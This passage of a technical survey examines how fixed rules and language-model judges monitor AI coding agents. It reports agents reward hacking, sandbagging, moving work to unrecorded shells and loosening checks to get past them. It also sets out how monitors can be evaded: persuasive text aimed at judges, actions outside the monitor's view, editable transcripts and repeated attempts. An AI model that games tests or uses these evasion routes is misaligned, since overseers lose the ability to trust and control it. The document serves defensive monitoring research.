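p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does further damage equivalent to losing 10 minutes. A bug whose early discovery saves an hour is then worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 21% sure of it (15/70). If early discovery saves only 6 minutes, the reviewer needs to be 94% sure (15/16), and if it saves less than the 5 minutes spent checking, the bug is never worth a comment. If it saves 100 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.25%.

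This explains why no single limit suits every alarm. Google's 10% limit makes sense for comments on ordinary code, while an alarm about the deletion of a company's database can be worth sending even if it is usually wrong. The formula treats F as fixed, but Coverity's experience suggests that each false alarm does more damage when users have already received many. A monitor can therefore use the low threshold for disasters only rarely.

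When GPT-5 reviewed code changes and saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and permission to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review helped further. A stricter reporting threshold could also have reduced false alarms, but the reviewer would probably have missed more real problems. Developers can still adjust how much it reports through written guidelines, from only the most certain and critical bugs to as many findings as possible.

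Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and after 46% on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's own agent. By Google's definition, about half of the comments were effective false positives, even though the tool was built to avoid them. That is far above Google's limit of 10%, but Google estimates its share from clicks, which leave out the warnings that developers silently ignore. A closer comparison is the FindBugs week at Google, when engineers fixed only 16% of the warnings they reviewed.

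Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms when a checker grades a model's code during training, where no person reads the verdicts, than when it reviews code for developers. They warn against using the same checker for both, partly because a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may learn to write in an overcautious or artificial way that frustrates users. They also worry that developers will treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Greater precision could make this worse, since people have more reason to trust a tool that seldom raises false alarms.

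### Honest failure mistaken for cheating

An agent can score higher than its work deserves because it cheated, or because it made mistakes that the score doesn't register. Mistakes are much more common, so a judge that looks for reward hacking but confuses the two will mostly accuse agents that were trying to do the job.

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which hacking and honest failure are both common. An agent has to match customer orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. It can also get a high score without cheating, by marking every order complete even though some of the recorded quantities are wrong.

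A program labelled each run by replaying it and then undoing the suspected cheating. In one example, two agents are each given six orders. The honest agent gets three wrong and marks all six complete. The other does three correctly and removes the rest from its list. Both score 100%, although each completed only half the orders correctly. When the program puts the missing orders back, the second agent's score drops to 50%. The honest agent removed no orders, so the program has nothing to undo in its run.

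The main comparison used 60 runs by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Fourteen contained an attempt to cheat and 35 were honest failures. Kezendirane gave two models the same evidence with different instructions. The narrow instructions name the two forbidden actions and exclude everything else. The broad ones define manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Cheating attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
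|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow instructions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad instructions | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, narrow instructions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad instructions | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

New instructions made the small judge either flag too much or miss too much. Gemini was much better at the task and had few false alarms with both sets of instructions. The rules did best, but their perfect recall is unsurprising because they test for almost the same two actions that the labels are based on.

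If 20 of 1,000 failed runs involved cheating, the small judge with narrow instructions would catch 19 of the cheats and raise about 560 false alarms. Gemini with broad instructions would catch 13 and raise about 28 false alarms. The estimate of 28 is imprecise because it is based on one false alarm in 35, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, or 147 false alarms.

In a further 300 runs by another small agent, the small judge with the narrow instructions flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes. It wasn't reacting to inflated scores, since almost all of those failures had a visible score below the agent's real progress because the agent had done work and forgotten to mark it complete. In the 60-run comparison, giving this judge extra evidence, in the form of a list of what each action had changed, raised its false alarms on honest failures from 10 to 20.

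Kezendirane then tried a form of cheating that neither the instructions nor the rules mentioned. The agent added extra orders to its list and completed them, which raised the share of completed orders while required ones stayed unfinished. In 25 scripted runs, Gemini usually described the cheating accurately but never flagged it, and the rules missed it too. Llama flagged all 25 runs. It flagged none of 25 similar-looking honest runs when it had only the ordinary log.

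But in all 25 cases Llama gave the false reason that the agent had removed orders from its list. A reviewer who checked the record would find no such removal and could reasonably dismiss the alarm. A correct alarm would then become an effective false positive, much like the real bugs that Coverity's customers rejected because they didn't understand the explanation.

These results come from one artificial task with small agents, and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is a light model that ran with minimal reasoning. Stronger judges may do better on unfamiliar cheating. A developer using a small, cheap judge should still test it on honest failures, because a test set of only cheats and successes would miss most of its false alarms.

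### Finding every case and estimating how many there are

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), Hall and Thompson tested larger judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. They used METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest judges caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs below its ability. Catching more cases meant raising more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such judges aren't yet practical when nearly every case must be caught, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

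The two jobs differ because errors that ruin individual verdicts can cancel out in a total. Suppose that a judge has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and that 2% of sessions are bad. It will flag

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.8%

of all sessions, and nearly three quarters of those flags will be wrong. Someone who knows the two error rates can still work backwards from the 6.8% to the true share:

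(0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 2%.

People don't get tired of the flags because they don't have to investigate them. However, the method needs an accurate false-positive rate. If the real rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 6.8% flag rate would mean that about 3% of sessions were bad, rather than about 2%.

A false-positive rate is difficult to measure that precisely. The dataset includes 8,229 runs presumed harmless without a full manual review, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If a test uses these runs as its harmless cases, a perfect judge would flag the mislabelled ones and appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. Some of a judge's apparent false alarms may therefore be misconduct that nobody had noticed.

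Training can also create false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to uncover hidden bad behaviour in other models by questioning them. It learned to manufacture alarming results when they rewarded it for those, and to report conclusions it hadn't established when they rewarded it for detecting a planted behaviour. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by making half of the training cases harmless, which kept false accusations rare. The auditor holds conversations rather than reading coding sessions, but a developer who trains a judge only on examples of misconduct runs a similar risk.

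### When the agent receives the alarm

Many alarms now go to the agent instead of a person, including auto mode's denials and the findings of GitHub's checks. The complaints that Coverity and Google recorded came from people with limited patience. A language model will read the fiftieth warning in a session as readily as the first, though very long sessions can affect its accuracy.

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes how one developer sent an analyser's warnings to an agent building a small internal web application. The warnings included instructions that let the agent either fix the problem or suppress the warning with a written reason. If a function was slightly too long or complicated, the agent could also raise the limit a little, so that the warning would return if the code got worse. Developers had previously found it tedious to decide on each warning individually.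 The agent did this work, and its list of exceptions was a good starting point for human review.

The agent also loosened a check to get past it, much like a user who allows all Python commands. It often raised the limit on function complexity, although it suggested good improvements when the developer pressed it. This was the one check for which the developer had forgotten to say that raising the limit should be a rare exception. The developer had permitted the agent to raise it, but the effect on later warnings is similar to that of a user allowing all Python commands.

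Some agents comply with warnings too readily. When warned about long files and functions, the agent split the code into smaller parts. This was often useful, but in the user interface it produced a growing chain of small components that passed more and more values to one another. The developer worried that too many warnings could lead an agent to keep redesigning code unnecessarily. A person usually ignores a pointless warning, but an agent may respond by rewriting working code and introduce a real bug.

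Compliance also hides false alarms. Google's limit works because developers ignore bad warnings or click "Not useful", which tells the check's owners about the problem. If an agent acts on every warning, a check could have no effective false positives and still be wrong most of the time. The written reasons for suppressed warnings restore some of this information if someone reads them. For auto mode, the equivalent would be to regularly review a sample of denials, including those after which the agent quietly found another way to finish the task.

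## Evasion: how each kind of monitor fails against an agent that avoids it

When an agent finishes a task another way after a denial, it may have found a safer route or just a route that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that does well against agents that ignore it can do badly against one that adapts to it.

### Evasion and ordinary misses

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) defines monitor evasion as learning to respond in ways that specifically lower a monitor's accuracy. Transluce uses the same term for any unauthorised weakening of a check on the agent's own work. Under the first definition, a miss counts as evasion only if the agent acted as it did partly because of the monitor.

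Suppose that in case B, the agent writes a special case that Ghosh's rule about copied values doesn't match. This is an ordinary miss if the agent would have written the same line with no monitor running, but it is evasion if agents start to write such lines more often once the rule is in force. Evasion doesn't require a plan, because training can produce it by rewarding whatever the monitor fails to flag. A single session rarely shows which it is, so researchers have to compare behaviour with and without the monitor.

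There is little evidence that current coding agents conceal their actions on their own initiative. Anthropic reports that in incidents where Claude misbehaved during cybersecurity exercises, the model never tried to hide evidence of what it had done. However, OpenAI's Astra was sometimes able to evade internal monitors when researchers told it to.

### When an action's form differs from its effect

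A monitor that reads a command or program has to infer its effect from the text, so a rule about text can miss a forbidden command written in an unusual form. For limits that must hold however the command is written, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system checks the effect itself, such as opening a file or contacting a server. A sandbox also applies fixed rules, so this weakness is specific to rules about text.

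Judges are less exposed because they can often work out what a disguised program does. Ghosh tested this with 140 scripted cheats, most of them disguised, and 20 honest runs designed to look suspicious:

| Monitor | Cheats caught (of 140) | Honest runs flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, full record | 140 | 0 |
| Rules on the host record | 119 | 0 |
| Keyword search | 65 | 20 |

The rules missed all 20 cheats of one kind and one cheat of another. Ghosh had predicted that the rules would beat the judge on three of the seven kinds, but both caught all 60 cheats of those three kinds.

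The rules did much better here than on the natural cheats in Ghosh's main comparison, where they caught 27 of 55, so disguise wasn't their main problem. Most of the scripted cheats were probably of kinds the rules were written to catch, while the real agents' special cases often matched no rule even though they were undisguised.

A script chose every disguise, so the test had no agent that was trying to evade detection or could learn from failed attempts. The judge's perfect score shows that it can see through these disguises, but an agent that kept searching might find one that it misses.

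### Text that influences the monitor

Language model judges are much more vulnerable to persuasion than rules are, because the agent writes much of the text that a judge bases its verdict on. A rule that compares a file path with a list gives the same result whatever the agent says about the file. Only rules whose result depends on the agent's statements, such as a claim that the tests passed, have the same weakness.

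The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training. In one, answers with no real content raised the average false-acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B but only 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Larger judges weren't reliably safer. These are old models that were grading short answers, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current judge would perform when reading a coding session. Ghosh's judge caught all 20 scripted cheats that came with a false explanation. But when OpenAI tested Auto-review, its blocking judge for Codex, Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which the judge could be misled into approving commands the user hadn't authorized.

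Auto mode's judge doesn't receive the agent's messages, which removes the agent's most direct way to persuade it. The agent can still include persuasive wording in the commands and code that the judge receives.

### Actions outside the monitor's view

Both kinds of monitor can miss actions that never reach them, as with Eisele's file-writing check and auto mode's exemption for ordinary edits. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, rules about tool calls also don't govern the processes those calls start. Whether an action escapes this way depends on where a developer attaches the monitor, not on how the monitor judges actions.

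In practice judges have larger gaps. They are slow and expensive, so developers use them on only a minority of actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could act inside Codex's sandbox, where the judge, Auto-review, never sees it, or submit a request that looks harmless. They say Auto-review shouldn't be understood as protection against scheming.

Ghosh tested whether a real agent would move its cheating to an unwatched place. Claude Sonnet 5.5 received 60 impossible tasks, a notice that the session was recorded, and a second shell that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded and unreviewed. Sonnet cheated on four tasks, compared with six when it had the notice but no second shell, and 24 when it had neither. It used the second shell in seven runs, for work such as reading the tests and searching for solutions, but wrote none of the four cheats through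 it.

The experiment was large enough to rule out a full return to the original rate of cheating, but it had only a 41% chance of detecting a return half that size.

### Records that the agent can change

Rules and judges are about equally vulnerable to a false record, since both decide from the evidence they receive. Ghosh demonstrated this with eight scripted agents, using simple keyword programs in place of the judge. Two agents were honest and six misbehaved, for example by falsely reporting success or sending a planted password out of the project. One also altered its own transcript afterwards.

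| Evidence | Misbehaving agents caught (of 6) |
|---|---|
| The agent's report, its test logs and the final code changes | 2 |
| Transcript that the agent could edit | 5 |
| The harness's own copy of the transcript | 6 |
| Signed host record, read by rules | 6 |

The program that checked the editable transcript missed only the agent that had altered it. The same program caught that agent when run on the harness's copy. A more intelligent judge might notice a clumsy alteration, but careful reading can't recover a deleted entry if the deletion left no gap.

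The signed record caught no more agents than the harness's unsigned copy did, but signing makes later changes detectable. When Ghosh removed four entries from a signed record, the signature verifier rejected it. The verifier is a fixed check, and a judge cannot replace it. The protection also depends on the agent being unable to access the signing keys, which outsiders have to take on trust.

Ghosh then ran Sonnet 40 times with a transcript it could edit. In half the runs, the instructions named the file and said a reviewer would read it. Sonnet never altered the transcript, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%. It never opened the folder either, so the runs don't show whether it would have left the transcript alone if it had noticed that it could edit it.

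### Are fixed rules easier to evade because agents can know them?

A common argument against fixed rules is that an agent can know them in advance and plan around them. The argument assumes that agents can learn the rules, that they can't learn how a language model judge will decide, and that an agent that knows a rule also knows how to evade it.

Agents can often learn the rules, since many projects keep them in files that the agent can read. Hiding the rules offers limited protection. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that a model in training can learn what a checker accepts from repeated feedback on its answers, without seeing the checker's source code. An agent at work gets similar feedback each time a monitor blocks it.

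But agents can learn about judges too. OpenAI has published the code of Codex's judge, and Anthropic lets users print auto mode's default policy. A judge's verdict on a borderline case is still harder to predict than a rule's, although unpredictability can help an agent that tries repeatedly. Suppose a judge blocks a harmful action 90% of the time and the agent proposes it three times. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

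1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

A rule that matches an action blocks it every time, but an agent may try to game a language model judge, which is one reason to limit the number of denials. Trębacz and colleagues stop a session after repeated denials to make such attempts less likely.

Whether knowing a rule helps an agent evade it depends on how the rule is built. A list of forbidden commands permits everything else, so an agent that knows the list also knows what it leaves out. Other rules block everything except what they list. If the operating system blocks all network traffic except to two named servers, an agent that knows this learns only which two servers it can reach. That helps it evade the rule only if one of the exceptions allows more than its author intended.

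A gap in a list of forbidden things causes no error, so it may go unnoticed until someone does damage through it, whereas a missing exception to a default refusal shows up the first time it blocks legitimate work. Anthropic uses both designs. It concedes that its list of allow rules to suspend in auto mode "will inevitably be incomplete". When the harness can't fully parse a command, it doesn't treat the command as read-only and asks for approval.

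Default refusal tempts users to write overly broad exceptions, and it can also do harm directly. Massacci, a computer scientist at the University of Trento, points out that the principle assumes denying access leaves the system in a safe state. If an agent is moving a database, refusing the last step might leave the data unusable.

Telling an agent that it is monitored can also make it behave better. Sonnet cheated on 22 of Ghosh's 60 impossible tasks when the prompt didn't mention monitoring, on eight when it announced an AI reviewer, and on six when it said only that the session was recorded. A plain instruction not to write special cases for tests reduced the number to one. Since that instruction didn't mention a monitor, the notices may have worked by reminding the model what was expected rather than through the threat of detection.

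The argument is therefore sound for lists of forbidden text, but it fails for narrow permissions that the operating system enforces.

### What happens when a judge is part of training

Reinforcement learning trains a model on many tasks and makes behaviour that got a high reward more likely. Developers can reduce the reward whenever a monitor flags cheating. The model can then get a higher reward by cheating less or by cheating in ways the monitor misses, and training reinforces whichever it finds.

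Wong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace its own tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run. They then used a larger model, Qwen3 235B, as a judge. The judge had a description of the task and of reward hacking in general, but not of the loophole. With this judge, the small model still ended up cheating in most runs.

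Two superficial features unrelated to whether the code worked became more common among the cheats. One rose from 5% of cheats without the judge to 29% with it, and the other from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly more likely to miss cheats that had these features, but the correlations with its accuracy were only about −0.03, so neither feature explains much of its failure. The feature with the strongest correlation, −0.12, didn't become more common.

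Checking the outputs with a different judge gave only limited protection. In three of the runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that gave the correct verdict except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors' errors were random, so a model couldn't learn to trigger them as it can with systematic errors.

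The rewards show why a falling detection rate is so damaging. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. Assume that a flag cost it 3 points. With a 90% accurate monitor, the expected reward for cheating was

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of attempts, so its expected reward was

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

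Honest behaviour earned more reward than cheating, but if the monitor's recall on cheating fell below 75% while its false-positive rate stayed the same, cheating would earn more and training would start to favour it.

Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen3 but hurt GLM. These results all come from one small model and a known loophole, and larger models could learn either subtler evasion or more honest solutions.

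Developers already use judges this way. During the Beam model's training, a judge examined solutions that passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks earned no reward (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

### Fixed rules face the same pressure

Training responds only to the reward, whether it comes from a language model judge or a fixed rule. If a rule accepts some wrong answers and the agent sometimes produces them, training makes those answers more common. The rule's error rate therefore rises even though the rule hasn't changed.

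Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Let a be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and r the share of correct answers that it rejects. If these errors are random, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − r and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

(1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r.

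Training still favours correct answers as long as they earn more reward on average than incorrect ones. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which left an average difference of only 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. However, another model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

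An error that the model could learn to exploit did far more harm. When a planted flaw made a rule accept any answer with a certain feature, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean rule. Unintended flaws can have a similar effect. One fixed checker for logic puzzles tested only the final labels, and a model trained with such rewards took a shortcut on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training against a program that only approximated the intended standard reduced the true reward in every replication run.

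Some rules offer much less to exploit. On one set of mathematics problems in the survey, a rule that matched final answers rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a mathematics model learned to exploit a model-based checker, while training with a rule-based one stayed stable. Rejecting correct answers slows learning, but it doesn't reward the model for wrong ones.

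Rules work less well for coding, because tests check a program on only some of its possible inputs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that tests accepted an incorrect solution for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, but for only 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. Careful test design evidently makes a large difference.

Developers can also keep changing the rules. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team penalised a coding model whenever its trace matched a list of suspicious patterns. A language model reviewed new traces after each stage of training, and the team added any recurring shortcuts to the list. On three benchmarks of software repairs, the monitor flagged an average of 37.8% of runs from a model trained without the penalty and 1.3% from one trained with it.

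The same monitor produced both percentages, so by themselves they can't show whether the model stopped cheating or cheated in unlisted ways. The total pass rate, including flagged and unflagged passes, was 68.8% for the model without the penalty and 61.1% for the model with it. The total would probably not have dropped if the penalised model had merely found equally effective shortcuts outside the list. Unflagged passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, which suggests that the penalised model had learned to solve more tasks properly. The Qwen Team still concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve.

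### Testing a monitor with deliberate attacks

Developers can hire people to attack the monitor and find its weaknesses before an agent does. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot in which the miss rate of auto mode's judge fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo inserted attacks into records of real sessions, ran existing benchmarks for monitors, and ran live tests modelled on an agent working against its overseers.

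The attacks that Apollo withheld matter most, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the judge to them. If the original judge missed 12 of every 100 withheld attacks, the revised judge would catch 6 of those 12 but miss about 2 of the 88 that the original caught, for a total of roughly 8 misses. The improvement therefore extended to new attacks. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

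The pilot also raised a design question for Apollo that more testing won't settle, which is when a monitor should block a risky change. Blocking it when the agent writes it causes more needless interruptions, while waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to act.

Such repairs may not last. In a training study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers hardened a judge against answers that had fooled it. The average number of wrong answers it accepted per run fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found other wrong answers that the hardened versions accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

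Trębacz and colleagues, writing about OpenAI's own judge, don't expect this class of system "to become a source of deterministic guarantees". A sandbox that blocks the network can provide such a guarantee for every action inside it, as long as the sandbox has no faults.

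## Ways of combining rules and judges, and when each pays

A sandbox can guarantee that an agent has no network access, but it can't determine whether a particular connection would help the user. A language model judge can assess that, though not always correctly. Developers therefore use rules and judges together. These combinations differ mainly in which monitor checks an action first and which makes the final decision.

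### When either monitor may flag, and when both must

Suppose a rule-based monitor has a recall of 49% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%, as Ghosh's rules did on the natural cheats in Truthgate. Suppose also that a judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% (invented figures). A developer could act when either monitor flags a session, or only when both do.

If the monitors' errors are independent and either may flag, a bad session gets through only when both miss it. The combined recall is

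1 − (0.51 × 0.10) = 94.9%.

A harmless session avoids a flag only if both monitors clear it, so the false-positive rate is

1 − (0.975 × 0.99) ≈ 3.5%.

If both the rules and the judge must flag a session, recall falls to 0.49 × 0.90 = 44.1% and the false-positive rate to 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.025%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 sessions, of which 200 are bad.

| | Bad sessions caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,800) | Precision |
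|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 98 | 245 | 29% |
| Judge alone | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| Either may flag | 190 | 341 | 36% |
| Both must flag | 88 | 2 | 97% |

Flagging a session when either the rule or the judge flags it catches 10 more bad sessions than the judge alone and adds 243 false alarms, or about 25 for each extra catch. This is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging a session only when both agree removes 96 of the judge's false alarms but loses 92 of its catches, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is about as bad as a false alarm, or less bad. Between these two thresholds, the judge alone is better.

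The break-even points depend on the base rate. If the same monitors checked single actions, of which one in 5,000 is bad, adding the rule's flags would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring the rule and the judge to agree would be worthwhile whenever a miss were less than about 106 times as bad.

These results also depend on the errors being independent. If the judge already catches every case that the rule catches, the rule adds nothing. Recall stays at 90%, and the developer still gets the rule's false alarms. In general, when either monitor may flag,

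combined recall = judge's recall + share of bad cases that the rule catches and the judge misses.

If the judge catches 90%, the second term can be anything from 0 to 10 percentage points. On Ghosh's natural cheats it was 0, because the judge caught all 55, including the 27 that the rules caught. Anthropic's study of planted commands came close to this. Human testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the judge's. A developer considering a second monitor should therefore test it on the cases that the first one misses, since its overall recall can be misleading.

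### A hard boundary with a judge for exceptions

One arrangement lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox and sends a judge only its requests to act outside it. OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, does this for Codex.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The judge reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The exact ratio depends on how a company sets up the sandbox.

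All seven denials may have been false alarms. In a separate sample of real requests that users had approved, the judge approved 99.1%. If those requests were all harmless, the judge wrongly denies about 0.9% of harmless requests, which would be six or seven out of 720. The sandbox keeps the number of false alarms low because most actions never reach the judge. At the same error rate, a judge that reviewed all 10,000 actions would wrongly deny about 90.

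Dangerous requests are too rare in OpenAI's traffic to measure recall, so Trębacz and colleagues used artificial ones. The judge denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the judge. The judge also caught 96.1% of sessions in the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark. That test counts a session as caught if the judge would reject any of its actions, even the wrong one.

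These results come from GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since changed the judge's prompt and evidence. The company warns that the judge can make mistakes, especially in unusual or hostile settings.

Codex's judge works from the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. It can therefore check where a value came from, which auto mode's judge often can't, but it is exposed to the agent's arguments and to hidden instructions in files. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

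How well this arrangement works depends on where the developer draws the boundary. OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox if too many routine actions reach the judge, instead of teaching the judge to approve them. For its own employees, OpenAI (2026) allows network connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Auto mode follows a similar order, but its first layer is mainly permission rules that the harness applies.

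### Broad rules with a judge to sort the hits

A rule whose hits are mostly false alarms can still be useful if a judge checks them before anyone acts on them. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used this arrangement to look for reward hacking by a small coding agent they had trained at Microsoft Research. Their rules searched each run for signs such as edits to test files, downloads from code-hosting sites and commands that read the project's history. The rules selected 546 of 2,499 runs, and three language models then judged those runs by majority vote. Only 31 were real cases, so the rules had a precision of 5.7%.

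The rules raised so many false alarms because most of the signs they flagged are common in honest work. For example, an agent may read old versions of a project to find out when a bug appeared, which is ordinary debugging. But if the history also contains the official fix, which developers added later, reading that fix gives away the answer. The judges could distinguish the two cases by comparing dates and contents. They also had the official fix, which helped them assess edited tests. In one task, the correct solution made a function return a value where it had previously raised an error, so an agent was right to change the old test to expect the new value.

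Because the runs were sorted first, the judges had to read only 22% of them. Sorting also raised the base rate from 1.2% among all runs to 5.7% among those selected. A judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 53% at the lower base rate and 84% at the higher one. The real gain in precision is probably smaller, because honest runs that trigger a rule look more suspicious than other honest runs and are easier to misjudge.

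The drawback is that the judges can't recover a case the rules miss. Nobody judged the other 1,953 runs. If 1% of them contained cheating, the rules missed about 20 cases and had a recall of only about 61%.

The paper's results are not fully consistent. The 31 cases are 1.2% of the runs, but the paper gives rates of 2.5% and 3.07% elsewhere. It also reports that the test environment blocked every attempt, for example by restoring the original tests before grading. But its worked example, which it calls "a confirmed effective reward-hacking case", is a run that received full marks for a change almost identical to the official fix.

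OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for security alerts. When the security software on an employee's computer reports unusual activity by Codex, a model reads the agent's logs to find out what the user had asked for and what the agent did. It then passes its analysis to the security team.

### What models discard when they sort warnings

Companies have the same problem with the warnings of ordinary static analysers. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 warnings from an analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent. People had already established that 328 were false and 105 were real bugs. One person takes about 10 minutes to check a warning, and a second person rechecks any warning the first considers false.

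Simply asking a language model about each warning worked badly. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o removed 45% of the false warnings and kept 66% of the real bugs. The best method used static analysis to extract the conditions under which a program would reach the reported error, then asked a model whether those conditions could all hold at once. Depending on the model, it removed 94–98% of the false warnings and kept 75–88% of the real bugs.

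With Claude Opus 4, this method would remove about 308 false warnings and 13 real ones. If checking a false warning takes 20 minutes and checking a real one takes 10, that saves about 105 hours, or eight hours for each bug missed. Running the model on the whole set costs about $52. Sorting the warnings this way is therefore worthwhile if a missed bug does less harm, on average, than losing a day's work. That may be true for an internal reporting tool but probably isn't for a payment system.

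Du and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, but newer models also discard real bugs. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 200 warnings about Android drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. Running as a Codex agent with access to the source code, the model dismissed 124 of the 160 false warnings, but also 18 of the 40 bugs. Telling the model to be especially careful not to miss bugs reduced the number of bugs it dismissed to 11 and barely changed the number of false warnings it dismissed.

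Dismissing a warning requires stronger evidence than confirming it, because a single run that triggers the error proves the bug is real, while a warning is false only if no run can trigger it. For example, one driver checked that a number was at most 16 before using it as a limit, but a large negative number could pass the check and then become positive when the program stored it in fewer bits. A human reviewer and an earlier system based on language models had both missed this bug.

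The losses also vary by type of bug. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of test programs with known security flaws. The agent wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. It missed no more than 2.4% in any of five categories where untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation. Its errors were concentrated in less obvious weaknesses, which it sometimes treated as mere advice on good practice. A company could let such an agent dismiss warnings in the categories where it is reliable and have people check the rest.

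Some evaluations can't detect these losses. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test on real projects in which a system dismissed 37 of 43 false warnings. The sample contained no confirmed bugs, so a program that dismissed everything would have scored higher.

### A model writes the checks and a program applies them

Li and colleagues reduced the losses by taking the final decision away from the language model. In their system, Evident, the model writes a small program that sets up the relevant part of the driver, and an analyser based on abstract interpretation checks whether the reported error can occur there. Evident dismisses the warning only if the analyser rules the error out. With GPT-5.5, it dismissed 102 false warnings, 22 fewer than the Codex agent, and did not dismiss any of the 40 bugs. Because the test included only 40 bugs, the true share of bugs that Evident would dismiss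 could be as high as 8.8%.

Li and colleagues tested whether changing the decision-maker mattered by giving GPT-5.5 the same analysis results and letting it decide which warnings to dismiss. It dismissed 98 false warnings and four real bugs. In three of those four cases, it made mistakes about how the programming language handles integers.

A mistake by the model can still affect the analyser's answer. In the driver with the faulty check, for example, the model might assume that the input is always between 0 and 16, and the analyser would correctly find no error in a program that differs from the real one. When the researchers let the model choose input values freely, the system missed nine bugs that it otherwise finds. Evident therefore makes the model use the full range of possible values and checks that it does.

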